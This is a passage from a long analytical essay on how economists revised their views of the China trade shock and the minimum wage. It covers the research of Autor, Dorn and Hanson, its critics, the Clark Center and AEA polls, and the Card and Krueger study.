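|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −59% | +6% | −69% | −122% |
| Middle third | −57% | +18% | −28% | −66% |
| Highest third | −61% | +15% | +45% | −1% |

The figures are percentages of one year's starting pay, calculated from the study's estimates for the same two levels of exposure. Several figures in the middle columns are imprecise. All three groups lost about the same amount at their original employer. The best-paid workers then made up nearly all of that loss, mostly by leaving manufacturing. The worst-paid workers tended to move to other factories, where Chinese competition often hurt them again, and they lost more than a year's pay in total.

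People who had been with their employer for less than five years lost about a year's pay, while those who had been there longer lost about 12% of a year's pay. Senior workers in the Pennsylvania research lost far more, a quarter of their earnings every year, but that research covered only people who had left shrinking firms. The figures here are averages over everyone in an industry, and seniority may have protected many of the longer-serving workers from layoffs.

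Autor and colleagues found that exposed workers had earnings in almost as many years as other workers, a difference of only about two weeks over the whole period. The study of commuting zones had found large falls in employment. The two results are compatible because the Social Security records count anyone who worked even a single day as employed for that year. Someone who is out of work for eight months of every year is counted as employed in those records but will probably be jobless when a census interviewer calls.

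Exposed workers also did not earn more in other parts of the country, which suggests that not many moved to find work. Disability benefits replaced only about 5% of the income they lost. As a check, the researchers looked at people who had worked in the same industries from 1976 to 1991, before the import boom, and found no significant loss of earnings.

This method can't detect the harm that the older theory predicted, because it compares similar workers in different industries. If Chinese imports lowered the pay of all unskilled Americans equally, as the theory of Stolper and Samuelson implies, the workers being compared would have lost the same amount and the study would find no difference between them. The study shows that a worker's industry mattered a great deal, but it can't show that the nationwide effect on unskilled pay was small.

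### The removed threat of higher tariffs

The two studies share an instrument and three authors, so an error in the instrument could affect both, and they do not count as independent evidence when applying Bayes's theorem. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) provided a different kind of evidence, based on American trade policy.

The United States had to renew its low tariffs on Chinese goods every year, or the rates would have risen sharply. The low rates became permanent when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Tariffs hardly changed, but the threat of an increase disappeared.

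That threat had been much more serious for some goods than for others. Suppose the tariff on lamps would have risen from 3% to 40% without renewal, and the tariff on a chemical from 3% to 8%. A company thinking of building a lamp factory in China would have had good reason to hesitate before 2001 and much less afterwards. Little would have changed for a company thinking of making the chemical there. If the threat mattered, American lamp makers should have lost more jobs after 2001 than American chemical makers.

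Pierce and Schott found that, across American manufacturing, the industries in which the threat had been greatest lost more jobs, and their imports from China grew faster. More American firms began importing in those industries, and more foreign-owned firms in China began exporting. In a 2014 version of the paper, they also compared the United States with the European Union, where trade policy towards China had not changed, and found that employment followed a different course there. That counts against explanations such as a new technology that affected the same industries everywhere.

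This helps explain why official forecasters, who concentrated on tariff cuts, expected so little from China's entry. It also helps explain the timing of the fall in American manufacturing employment, which had been declining slowly for years but dropped from about 17.3 million to 12.3 million after 2000 (LaRose 2016, *Was China Behind a Manufacturing Decline?*).

The result still concerns differences between industries, and some of the same industries drive the results of all three studies. But the tariff threat came from American law, while the first study's instrument relied on other countries' purchases, so a flaw in that instrument would not automatically affect this result. An economist who doubted the first study because of its instrument should have taken this one as substantial new evidence.

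### From local gaps to a national total

All these findings are relative effects, so a national total requires an assumption about places and industries with little exposure.

Autor and colleagues did the calculation for manufacturing in three steps:

1. Chinese imports per worker rose by $1,140 in the 1990s and by $1,840 from 2000 to 2007. At 0.60 percentage points for each $1,000, that would have lowered the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing by 0.68 points and then by 1.10 points. Together these make up 44% of the actual fall.
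2. Some of the growth in imports came from American demand, which probably did less harm. The authors estimated that 48% of the variation in exposure came from Chinese supply, and counted only that part. This lowered the share of the fall that they attributed to China from 44% to 21%.
3. They multiplied the result by the working-age population. The total was 548,000 manufacturing jobs in the first period and 982,000 in the second, or 1.53 million.

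The calculation assumes that Chinese imports would have neither created nor destroyed manufacturing jobs in a zone with no exposure. This assumption cannot be tested with the data. If trade with China created factory jobs throughout the country, for instance by making parts cheaper, the 1.53 million estimate is too high. If trade reduced spending everywhere, the estimate is too low.

The authors defended the assumption by pointing to the trade deficit. In their model, when trade is balanced, some regions lose sales to China and others gain export orders, so national demand for factory labour need not fall. But in the 2000s China sold far more than it bought. Its current-account surplus averaged 5% of its GDP, and the United States ran a deficit equal to the same share of its own GDP. The offsetting export orders therefore did not arrive, at least while the imbalance lasted.

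The best-known national figure is larger. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price estimated that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. This estimate does not contradict the 1.53 million, because it covers the whole economy and a different period. It also includes jobs lost at suppliers, such as a mill that sold cloth to a clothing factory that closed. The 2.0 million figure comes from comparing industries and their suppliers, and the 2.4 million figure from comparing commuting zones, which also captures the effect on local shops and services.

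Reviewing this research in *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) report that studies of the United States found significant job losses among suppliers but no clear gains among firms that buy Chinese goods as inputs, although those firms might have been expected to hire more people.

Evidence from other countries in the same review supports the argument about trade balances. Job losses were especially large in the United States and Britain, where imports from China rose sharply and exports did not. They were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold China much more than before. In Japan, places that specialised in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, because many of the imports were parts for Japanese factories and exports were growing too. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that a large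 rise in Chinese imports need not cause a net loss of jobs.

Even Schott and Pierce were cautious about national totals. *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018), which they wrote with Teresa Fort, examined American manufacturing by industry, firm, plant and region. They concluded that the data supported both trade and technology as explanations, and that it was hard to estimate how much each had contributed overall. The evidence that exposed places did worse than others is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of jobs lost nationwide.

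None of these totals measures whether the country gained or lost from trade with China. Autor and colleagues wrote that their findings did not contradict the theory that it gains overall. They did estimate two costs that would reduce the gain:

- **The cost of raising taxes to pay for more benefits.** The benefits themselves are a transfer from some Americans to others, but taxes discourage useful activity, by about 40 cents for each dollar raised. By 2007 this cost about $33 a year per American.
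- **The cost to people who wanted to work and could not.** Wages had fallen slightly, and some people would have chosen to stop working for that reason. The authors estimated that this accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in employment. Allowing for the value of free time to the rest, they put the loss at about $112 a year per American.

These costs shrink as the affected workers retire, but the gains from trade should last. The authors had no comparable estimate of those gains. In 2016 Autor and colleagues argued that economists had failed to foresee the damage and now had to measure the benefits instead of relying on theory.

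### Places recovered, but mostly not the same people

The data in the first studies ended in 2007, while Chinese imports were still rising, so they could not rule out the older view that workers and towns would adjust given time. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson extended the analysis to 2019. Import competition had levelled off around 2010, so exposed places had had almost a decade to recover. In 2019 they still had lower manufacturing employment, a smaller proportion of people in work and lower income per head than they would have had with less exposure.

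The Social Security study had followed workers and the other studies had followed places, but none had connected the two. Autor and colleagues connected them in a 2025 study, using Census Bureau records for 2000 to 2019 that showed who left each job, who took the new ones and where those people had been before.

They found that after 2010, exposed places regained more jobs than they had lost. Manufacturing never recovered, but jobs in other industries grew faster than in less exposed places. This finding and the 2021 result can both be true, because the 2021 result divides the number of jobs by the number of people. Suppose a town goes from 1,000 adults and 700 jobs to 1,100 adults and 740 jobs. It has gained 40 jobs, but the proportion of adults in work has fallen from 70% to about 67%.

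Population grew in this way partly because older factory workers stayed. Manufacturing workers in exposed places were less likely than others to end up working in another commuting zone. According to the 2024 working paper *Places versus People*, these places recovered mainly by adding workers who had been below working age when the shock occurred. Many of the other added workers were immigrants in their first American jobs. Autor and colleagues note in their summary of the final version that former factory workers who changed industry contributed very little to the recovery.

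The new jobs were mostly in restaurants and hotels, shops, local medical services and schools, which tend to pay less than other industries for comparable workers. Women, university graduates, ethnic minorities and the foreign-born gained the most from these jobs.

On average, the original manufacturing workers did not recover. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, though most did not stop working. Those who had started with low pay and no university education fared worst. Two decades after China joined the World Trade Organization, many of them still lived in the same places. Autor and colleagues suggest that much of the younger generation's work there was serving local families and older residents who no longer worked.

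A local economy may therefore seem to have adjusted even if the workers who lost their jobs have not recovered. A count of local jobs, like the state averages that Blanchard and Katz used, cannot show whether a woman who lost her job in a furniture factory in 2002 ever earned as much again. A subsidy that attracts employers to her town may create jobs that go mostly to younger people and newcomers, so policies meant to help her, such as retraining or wage support, would have to reach her directly.

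## How economists answered the China shock studies, 2012 to 2026

Within a few years, most economists seem to have accepted that Chinese imports had badly hurt some American towns and their factory workers. They argued for much longer about the size of the damage, and still disagree about whether the country as a whole lost jobs. Very few came to favour tariffs.

### When opinion changed

| Event | Date | Time since China joined the World Trade Organization (December 2001) |
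|---|---|---|
| *The China Syndrome* circulates as a working paper | May 2012 | 10 years 5 months |
| The American Economic Review publishes it | October 2013 | 11 years 10 months |
| Autor and colleagues publish their review article online | August 2016 | 14 years 8 months |
| Donald Trump wins the US presidential election | November 2016 | 14 years 11 months |

Chinese exports were already growing fast in the 1990s, so counting from 2001 is generous to economists.

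The 2016 review had a great impact on economists, but later polls show no collapse in their support for free trade. They don't bear out the view of the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that the review shattered the profession's consensus that free trade is good.

In the polls described below, the Clark Center did not ask whether displaced workers recover, so the evidence for when the recognition lag ended is weaker. By 2017 the main critics of the China research were disputing the size of the local damage, not whether it had happened. In 2018 Krugman wrote that he and others had made a serious mistake. If opinion shifted between 2016 and 2018, the lag was about 15 to 17 years. Economists had no credible estimate for more than ten of those years, then took four to six years to respond to one.

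### Rothwell's separate decades

Jonathan Rothwell, an economist at the polling company Gallup, made the best-known attack on the 2013 study. Autor, Dorn and Hanson had estimated one effect for the 1990s and the years 2000 to 2007 combined, and Rothwell estimated each period separately. For each $1,000 of exposure, he found that the fall in manufacturing employment was 21% smaller than the original estimate for 2000 to 2007 and 63% smaller for the 1990s, or about 0.47 and 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.60. The percentages come from Scott Winship's summary in *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington.

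Both estimates are smaller than the combined one, probably because American manufacturing had other troubles in the 2000s, when imports were growing fastest. Suppose a strong dollar destroys 5% of all factory jobs in the 2000s and none in the 1990s. A zone with 20% of its workers in factories loses 1% of its jobs, and a zone with 10% loses 0.5%. The first zone probably also has more exposure to China. If economists use a statistical model in which factories were equally risky in both decades, they will attribute to imports some of the job losses caused by the strong dollar.

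Several other effects shrank or became too weak to distinguish from zero when Rothwell split the data. The Economist pointed out in *Economists argue about the impact of Chinese imports on America* (2017) that this proved little, because smaller samples make real effects harder to detect.

In *Comment on Jonathan Rothwell's Critique of Autor, Dorn, and Hanson (2013)*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017) replied that Rothwell had let the influence of a zone's manufacturing share vary between decades, but not the influence of imports, which he doubted. When they let both vary, they could still reject the hypothesis that imports had no effect in either decade for 17 of the 22 outcomes. The fall in manufacturing employment held up in every version. They accepted that the results for average wages were weaker and referred readers to their study of Social Security records, which follows individuals.

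This rebuts the claim that there was no effect. But Rothwell's figures for manufacturing implied a smaller effect, and rejecting zero doesn't settle whether the right number is 0.60 or 0.25. Much of the reply came from the three economists' referee report on Rothwell's paper for a journal, which rejected the paper. Journals often consult economists about critiques of their work, but this meant that the three helped to judge a paper criticizing them.

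### When to trust the instrument

Later econometric work justified Rothwell's adjustment better than he had. In 2022 Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel set out when researchers can trust an instrument that combines industry-wide import growth with local job shares. Import growth in each industry must be unrelated to whatever else was hurting that industry, but industries need not be spread randomly across the country.

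The 2013 instrument covers only manufacturing, so a zone with a larger manufacturing share automatically scores higher, and by a wider margin in the decade when imports grew faster. Adjusting for each zone's manufacturing share separately in each decade corrects this and reduces the estimated effect on manufacturing employment by 55%, to about 0.27 percentage points. Rothwell had made a similar adjustment, which Autor and his co-authors had called arbitrary and selective.

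In 2019, Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales identified a separate problem in how the margins of error were calculated. Two distant towns that both make furniture tend to experience the same unmeasured shocks, so 722 zones contain less independent information than their number suggests. To see how much this mattered, they replaced the real industry shocks with random numbers, which cannot have affected anyone's job. A test at the usual 5% level should have found an effect in about 5% of trials, but commonly used tests found one in up to 55%. The correct margins for the China study are wider, although the fall in manufacturing employment is still statistically different from zero.

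Winship collected other attempts to improve on the original estimate.

| Change to the method | Local loss of manufacturing jobs, compared with the 2013 estimate |
|---|---|
| Use better industry codes | 23% smaller |
| Use only years with a full economic census | 38% smaller |
| Use only 1997 to 2007 | 58% smaller |
| Count only the value added outside the United States | 55% smaller |
| Measure imports against domestic purchases instead of employment | Nearly three times as large |

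The last row comes from the 2016 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and others. Another re-estimate was so imprecise that two of its three versions showed exposed zones gaining factory jobs.

Winship suggests that fixing all the problems at once would shrink the effect further, because most of these papers fix only one. That is possible, but some of the corrections probably overlap. Rothwell, for example, made nearly the same adjustment as Borusyak and colleagues, so subtracting both would count much of the same correction twice. On this evidence, an economist who accepted 0.60 points in 2013 should now think the local effect was perhaps half as large, but still be fairly confident that it was negative.

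### Housing

In March 2017 Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu argued that the 2013 study had confused the effect of imports with the effect of the housing boom. Places that competed with China also tended to have weaker housing markets, and so fewer construction jobs. According to AIER, a free-market research institute, allowing for this would halve the estimated effect, to about 800,000 lost jobs.

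Autor, Dorn and Hanson replied in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu's Comment* that the evidence did not support this critique. As AIER summarises their argument, imports helped to cause the weak housing market. A laid-off worker is unlikely to buy a bigger house. If so, adjusting for house prices leaves out part of the damage that the study was meant to measure.

The critics came to hold a similar view. By 2019, Feenstra, Ma and Xu described housing as a channel that magnified the effect of imports, and estimated that total job losses would have been less than half as large if house prices had not responded. Their calculations had hardly changed, but they now took them to describe how the damage spread.

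### One worker in 22

Winship also accepts the original estimate for the sake of argument and asks how many people it represents. He imagines two zones, each starting with 200,000 people of working age and 20,000 factory workers. One is at the 90th percentile of exposure and the other at the 10th. By 2007 the more exposed zone would have had about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the other, or one in seven.

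In a milder comparison, the gap is 900, or one factory worker in 22. Winship's wording suggests that he is comparing a heavily exposed zone with a typical one, but the 2013 study's figures give a gap of 900 between a typical zone and a barely exposed one. The gap between a heavily exposed zone and a typical one would be about 1,800, or one worker in 11.

Winship doubts that losses of this size could have produced a populist revolt by themselves. He may be right, but a loss that is small on average can still be disastrous in a few places. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, which Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote in 2025, also describes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs as modest relative to the national labour market. They worry instead that so many of those jobs were lost in the same towns.

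### From local losses to a national total

Autor and Hanson wrote in *We Warned About the First China Shock* (July 2025) that China had helped to erase nearly a quarter of American manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2007. Joseph Steinberg, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected in a series of posts that they had treated a relative effect as a national one. He argued that only a general equilibrium model, in which every market responds to every other, can give a national total. himaginary (2025) reproduces the posts in *中国ショックのセカンドインパクトに備えよ*.

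Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro published the best-known model of this kind in 2019. Caliendo and Parro (2022), in *Lessons from U.S.-China Trade Relations*, explain how it works. It divides the United States into more than 1,000 labour markets, each consisting of one industry in one state. When Chinese factories become more productive, their American competitors shrink, firms that buy Chinese parts expand, and prices fall. Workers then decide whether to move by comparing the value of each market:

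value of a labour market = log(wage ÷ prices) + value of the choices it leaves open later, after moving costs

Moving is costly and people have their own reasons for liking a place, so they respond to better pay elsewhere slowly.

In this model, Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 16% of the actual decline. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated a loss of 982,000 for the same years. The work of Borusyak and colleagues would suggest reducing that estimate by 55%, to about 440,000, so the two methods may disagree less than they seem to. In the model, jobs in construction, shops and other services increased, and national welfare rose by the equivalent of a 0.2% increase in consumption. Real wages fell at first in about 47% of labour markets, but only about 4% of all markets were worse off in the long run.

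The model takes the size of the shock from the 2013 study's import data, so it is not independent evidence about how much Chinese competition grew. Its optimistic result for total employment also depends on how it treats people without work. To reproduce the rise in unemployment that Autor and colleagues had found, other economists had to add to a similar model the assumption that employers cannot easily cut wages. Models without that assumption may overstate how easily displaced workers find new jobs.

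Even in the optimistic models, some groups lose heavily. In one by Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi, the average gain was 0.22%, but groups making up 15.9% of the population lost, some of them by up to five times the average gain. In 2021, Autor and colleagues also concluded that most Americans gained and a minority lost. They estimated that 82 of the 722 commuting zones, with 6.3% of the population, lost income even after allowing for cheaper goods.

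### Jobs gained elsewhere

Cheap Chinese parts may also have created American jobs. Zhi Wang and colleagues included both firms that bought Chinese inputs and firms that competed with Chinese goods, and found that employment in the average region rose by 1.27%. Discussing a later paper by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, Bertrand (2021) saw no clear reason to leave out the effect of cheaper inputs, except perhaps that their earlier research had done so. Their later review of American studies found no clear gains among firms that buy Chinese inputs, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

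Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in confidential Census Bureau records that imports from China increased service employment, especially in places with many graduates. James Heckman, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and Hanming Fang relied on both lines of research in a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *The Real Story of the China Shock*. They wrote that import competition "shifted jobs rather than eliminated them". The Midwest and South lost factory jobs, while the West Coast and Northeast gained service jobs.

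Heckman and Fang wrote that most displaced workers stayed where they were and that those who lost good factory jobs often struggled, so they did not return to the old belief in quick adjustment. A new job in Seattle adds to the national total but does little for a furniture worker who stays in North Carolina. Pethokoukis (2025) reports in *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* that they blamed automation for most of the decline in manufacturing and opposed tariffs.

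Exports may also have offset job losses. AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025) describes research finding that growth in American exports to the whole world created almost as many jobs as Chinese imports destroyed between 1991 and 2011. But many of those exports would have grown without any trade with China. The comparison shows that factories had other sources of demand, but it doesn't show that trade with China created enough jobs to replace those it destroyed.

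The same article reports a study by Zhuokai Huang, Benny Kleinman, Ernest Liu and Stephen Redding that covers 1960 to 2020. They found that productivity growth in Japan and China lowered American income relative to other countries but raised American welfare, because the world could produce more. This supports the old belief that the country gains overall, but the study doesn't test whether those who lost out recovered.

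Any national estimate of job losses also depends on what would have happened without Chinese imports. Winship argues that Vietnam and other poor countries would have supplied some of the same goods, and that American firms might have automated faster. Either way, stopping Chinese imports would have saved fewer jobs than the estimates imply. He also notes that the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing fell by 1.9% a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0% a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break. This evidence is weaker, because a 20-year average can hide a collapse in the first decade followed by stability in the second.

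Some estimates in public debate also exaggerated the losses. In May 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that 3.7 million Americans had lost their jobs because of the China shock, citing Autor, Dorn and Hanson. Winship replied in Civitas Outlook (2025) that the figure did not appear in their papers and was probably at least two to four times too high.

### What later polls asked

One Clark Center poll asked whether American presidents' weakness in trade negotiations was an important reason many workers in Michigan and Ohio had lost jobs, and 64% of the panel disagreed while 5% agreed. CEPR (2018), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, took this as evidence that economists were still denying the harm after seeing the China research.

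The question does not support that reading, because it was about negotiators. Economists could disagree with the statement whether they fully accepted the China findings or rejected them. In comments on the Clark Center's *Trade and Toughness*, Acemoglu wrote that trade with China had caused large falls in employment but that the main remedy should be help for workers. Joseph Altonji of Yale agreed that trade had hurt blue-collar manufacturing workers.

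The Clark Center later put its questions about trade with China to its European panel, just after the United States had imposed new tariffs on steel. Hélène Rey of London Business School cited recent research on how Chinese imports had harmed workers and their health. Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics, who won a Nobel prize for research on unemployment, wrote that workers in competing industries "are made better off if they move to new jobs", but the American evidence had called into question whether they do move.

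Economists' opinion of tariffs hardly changed. The American panel unanimously rejected the idea that Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs would improve Americans' welfare, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In another poll in 2018, 94% of the panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that global supply chains had probably made tariffs substantially more costly than they were 25 years earlier. The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025), which reports that poll and an October 2025 conference, describes a consensus that tariffs would damage the American economy, with debate only about how much.

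Panelists were less certain about particular industries. When the Clark Center asked whether doubling tariffs on Chinese solar components would substantially increase American clean-technology employment within five years, 40% disagreed, 18% agreed and 38% were uncertain. But 74% agreed that new tariffs and trade wars would measurably slow global growth. Many apparently thought a tariff might create jobs in the protected industry and still be bad policy.

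### Which beliefs changed

| | Common view around 2000 | Common view by the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Imports eliminate some jobs but not jobs in total | The same, with more dispute about the total |
| **Size and duration** | Losses are small and workers soon recover | Losses are large in exposed places, and many workers never recover |
| **Who loses** | Low-skilled workers across the country | Workers in particular industries and towns, especially the low-paid |
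| **Policy** | Free trade, with help for the losers | Free trade, with more attention to the losers |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on what economists have written, since no poll covers all of it. The biggest change is in the second row. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* found that former manufacturing workers who moved to other sectors accounted for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment in exposed places, which makes the claim that adjustment is quick very hard to defend now.

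Regional economists had seen some evidence against quick adjustment much earlier but set it aside. Glaeser (2021) recalls a 1994 study which found that European regions adjusted because men of prime working age left the labour force. His own research with David Maré found that high unemployment persisted in American cities for 30 years. These results "seemed irrelevant" to large American regions, which economists considered dynamic. The leading theory also assumed that people would keep moving until similar workers were equally well off everywhere.

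Krugman made a similar admission in his 2018 essay *Globalization: What Did We Miss?* He wrote that economists in the 1990s had asked how trade affected broad groups, such as workers without a degree, and had paid too little attention to particular industries and communities. He called this a major mistake and said he had shared in it. Economists had also failed to foresee how fast imports from poor countries would grow after their data ended. Krugman still opposed protection, partly because reversing the growth of trade would displace workers again.

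Economists could reasonably give up the belief in quick adjustment and still oppose tariffs, because the China studies had not measured the gains from trade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson themselves supported the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement among twelve countries, according to the economist Scott Sumner's post *Rothwell on Autor, Dorn and Hanson* on The Money Illusion.

After 2018 economists also had direct evidence on tariffs. Caliendo and Parro report that American buyers, not Chinese sellers, paid almost all the cost of the new tariffs in the first two years. In their own model, the trade war reduced American welfare by 0.1%. They concluded that the tariffs had very little effect on employment and did not reverse the damage of the China shock. The tariffs could have failed to reverse the damage even if it was large, because an industry that has closed its factories and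 lost its skilled workers does not easily return.

Cafe Hayek (2019), a free-market economics blog, offers a weaker defence of the old policy, arguing that a few studies cannot overturn the well-established theory that trade has no effect on the total number of jobs. Under Bayes's theorem, strong earlier evidence for that theory would justify losing confidence in it only slowly. But that evidence gives no reason to doubt that displaced workers stayed poor, because the theory concerns only the national total.

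### Textbooks, seminars and the public

Sumner thought there was little new in the China findings. He wrote in reply to a reader that harm to particular groups is "extensively covered in every single EC101 textbook". He also argued that before 2008 the Federal Reserve would have cut interest rates to offset any spending lost to imports, and that the study was therefore consistent with no net loss of jobs.

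Economists can fairly say they taught that trade has losers, and 33 of the 34 who answered the early Clark Center poll publicly agreed that trade with China made some Americans worse off. But they mainly taught that low-skilled wages would fall across the country. A student who knew the standard theory perfectly would not have predicted that unemployment in furniture towns would stay high for at least a decade.

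Just after the 2016 election, Dani Rodrik of Harvard made the more serious charge that economists had kept quiet in public about their doubts over free trade for fear of helping protectionists, and had lost credibility as a result. In *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), he had imagined a journalist asking an economist whether free trade with some country is a good idea. The economist says yes without hesitation. If a student asks the same question in a graduate seminar, the economist gives a long list of conditions about who gains, who loses and what the government does for them.

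Autor's remark supports part of this charge. He said that economists claimed in policy debates, though not in textbooks, that trade makes nobody worse off. That difference explains why the public heard too little about the losers, but not why economists were wrong about how workers would adjust. Glaeser and Krugman describe economists who sincerely believed that workers would move and recover, so on that subject economists probably told journalists much the same thing they said in seminars.

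## The minimum wage and jobs, 1978 to 2026

Economists' views on the minimum wage are much easier to follow than their views on displaced workers, because since 1976 respondents to the AEA survey have said whether they agree that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers.

### Five rounds of one question

About 90% of the economists surveyed agreed in the first round, which writers often date to 1978. That round drew its sample differently from the later ones, for which Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez give comparable results.

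| Round | Agree | Agree with proviso | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| 2011 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| 2020–21 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% |

*Raising the floor* (2020), an article in The Economist, gives a figure of 79% for 1992. The figure comes from the 1990 round, whose results appeared in 1992. That sample included a separate group of evolutionary economists. Excluding that group and anyone who did not answer the question gives combined agreement of 82%.

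Since 1990, unqualified agreement has halved and disagreement has doubled. The largest shift came in the 1990s, just after David Card and Alan Krueger published research that found no job losses. According to *Minimum wage Surveys of economists*, the economists who ran the 2000 survey thought this research and the debate about it were the likely cause.

Even so, 65% of respondents in 2020–21 accepted the statement, either outright or with a proviso. The three answers drew almost equal shares, so the survey's entropy measure was close to its maximum, which indicates the least consensus. If minimum wages do little harm to employment, the recognition lag has not ended.

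### Three votes with three wordings

The Clark Center panel has voted on the subject three times, and its answers seem to move in the opposite direction.

| Year | Minimum wage | Predicted effect on low-wage or low-skilled workers | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 | "Noticeably harder" to find work | 34% | 24% | 32% |
| 2015 | $15 by 2020 | Employment "substantially lower" | 26% | 38% | about 25% |
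| 2021 | $15 | Lower employment "in many states" | 45% | 33% | 14% |

The 2015 figures for "agree" and "uncertain" come from Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*, and the 2021 figures from National Review (2021). The Cato Institute gives 50%, 34% and 16% for 2021, probably because it used the results weighted by confidence.

The rise from 26% to 45% does not show that panelists became more pessimistic, because the 2021 statement dropped the word "substantially". Richard Schmalensee told the Clark Center in 2013 that he expected some effect but thought "noticeably" was too strong. In 2015 he wrote, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." In 2021 he again expected some effect but doubted that it would be large. An economist who held that opinion throughout could have disagreed with the first statement, been unsure about the second and agreed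 with the third. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked how he should vote if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%.

The panel is even less comparable with the AEA survey. FEE, a free-market think tank, quotes a Bloomberg article that compares the 90% from 1978 with the panel's 26% from 2015. Different people answered different questions, and the AEA statement does not specify a level for the minimum wage or a substantial effect.

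In the 2013 vote, the panel's views on policy also differed from its views on jobs. The panel split evenly on whether a $9 minimum would noticeably hurt job seekers, but 47% thought a $9 minimum indexed to inflation would be desirable, and only 11% disagreed. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small loss of jobs and higher total earnings for low-skilled workers.

### One restaurant, two theories

The old consensus was based on the competitive model, in which employers can hire as many people as they like at the going wage. In a restaurant, for example, the tenth worker might bring in $15 an hour after the cost of ingredients, the eleventh $14, the twelfth $13 and so on. At a going wage of $10, the manager hires 15 people, because the fifteenth brings in exactly $10. A minimum wage of $11 reduces that to 14.

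Under monopsony, the manager has to raise pay to attract more staff. The word originally meant a market with a single buyer, but an employer has some of a single buyer's power over pay wherever workers cannot easily find or move to another job. Suppose ten people will work at the restaurant for $10 an hour, eleven for $10.50 and twelve for $11. Everyone gets the same pay, so hiring the eleventh person raises the hourly wage bill from $100 to $115.50. The extra $15.50 is more than the $14 she brings in, so the manager stops at ten.

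Under a minimum wage of $11, the manager has to pay everyone $11 anyway, so the eleventh and twelfth workers now cost only $11 each, and it makes sense to hire both.

| Minimum wage | Workers hired, competitive market | Workers hired, monopsony |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 |
| $11 | 14 | 12 |
| $12 | 13 | 13 |
| $13 | 12 | 12 |
| $16 | 9 | 9 |

The two columns are the same from $12 upwards, and at $16 even the employer with monopsony power has fewer staff than it would with no minimum. So monopsony implies only that minimum wages can rise to a certain point, which depends on local pay and productivity, without reducing employment. An economist could accept every study of a modest increase and still expect a large one to destroy jobs.

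Before the 1990s the evidence seemed to favour the competitive model. Economists compared changes in the minimum wage with changes in national teenage employment, and usually concluded that a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1% to 3%, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages*. In 1987 even the New York Times ran an editorial headed "The Right Minimum Wage: $0", which cited a "virtual consensus" among economists, according to the Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage?* (2021).

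### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania kept the federal minimum of $4.25. To test the effect, Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants, 331 in New Jersey and 79 in eastern Pennsylvania, shortly before the increase and again late in the year. They published the results in 1994.

| Average staff per restaurant (full-time equivalent) | Before | After | Change |
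|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
| Difference | | | +2.75 |

Based on the older estimates, which were for teenagers, a 19% increase in the minimum wage would have reduced employment by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 workers per restaurant. Instead, New Jersey's restaurants gained almost three workers per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania's.

Most of that gain came from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether New Jersey would have had a similar fall without the increase. Card and Krueger checked this by comparing restaurants within New Jersey. Those that already paid $5 or more, which the law barely affected, cut staff about as much as Pennsylvania's did, while those that had paid $4.25 added some. This makes it less likely that Pennsylvania was a bad comparison.

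The usual margin of error was just small enough to rule out zero effect. But it was calculated as if the hundreds of restaurants were independent evidence, and anything else that happened to New Jersey in 1992 would have affected all of its restaurants together. In an interview with Zipperer for *Equitable Growth in Conversation*, Card acknowledged that natural experiments have this weakness, and that a study may really have only two units, the two states.

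Some critics rejected the finding on theoretical grounds. In 1995 Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee wrote that the loss of jobs was "simply a matter of price theory" and needed no elaborate analysis. Otherwise, they argued, the minimum wage could just as well be $1 million an hour. That argument counters the view that no minimum wage could ever reduce employment, but Card and Krueger had studied an increase of 80 cents an hour.

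### The payroll records

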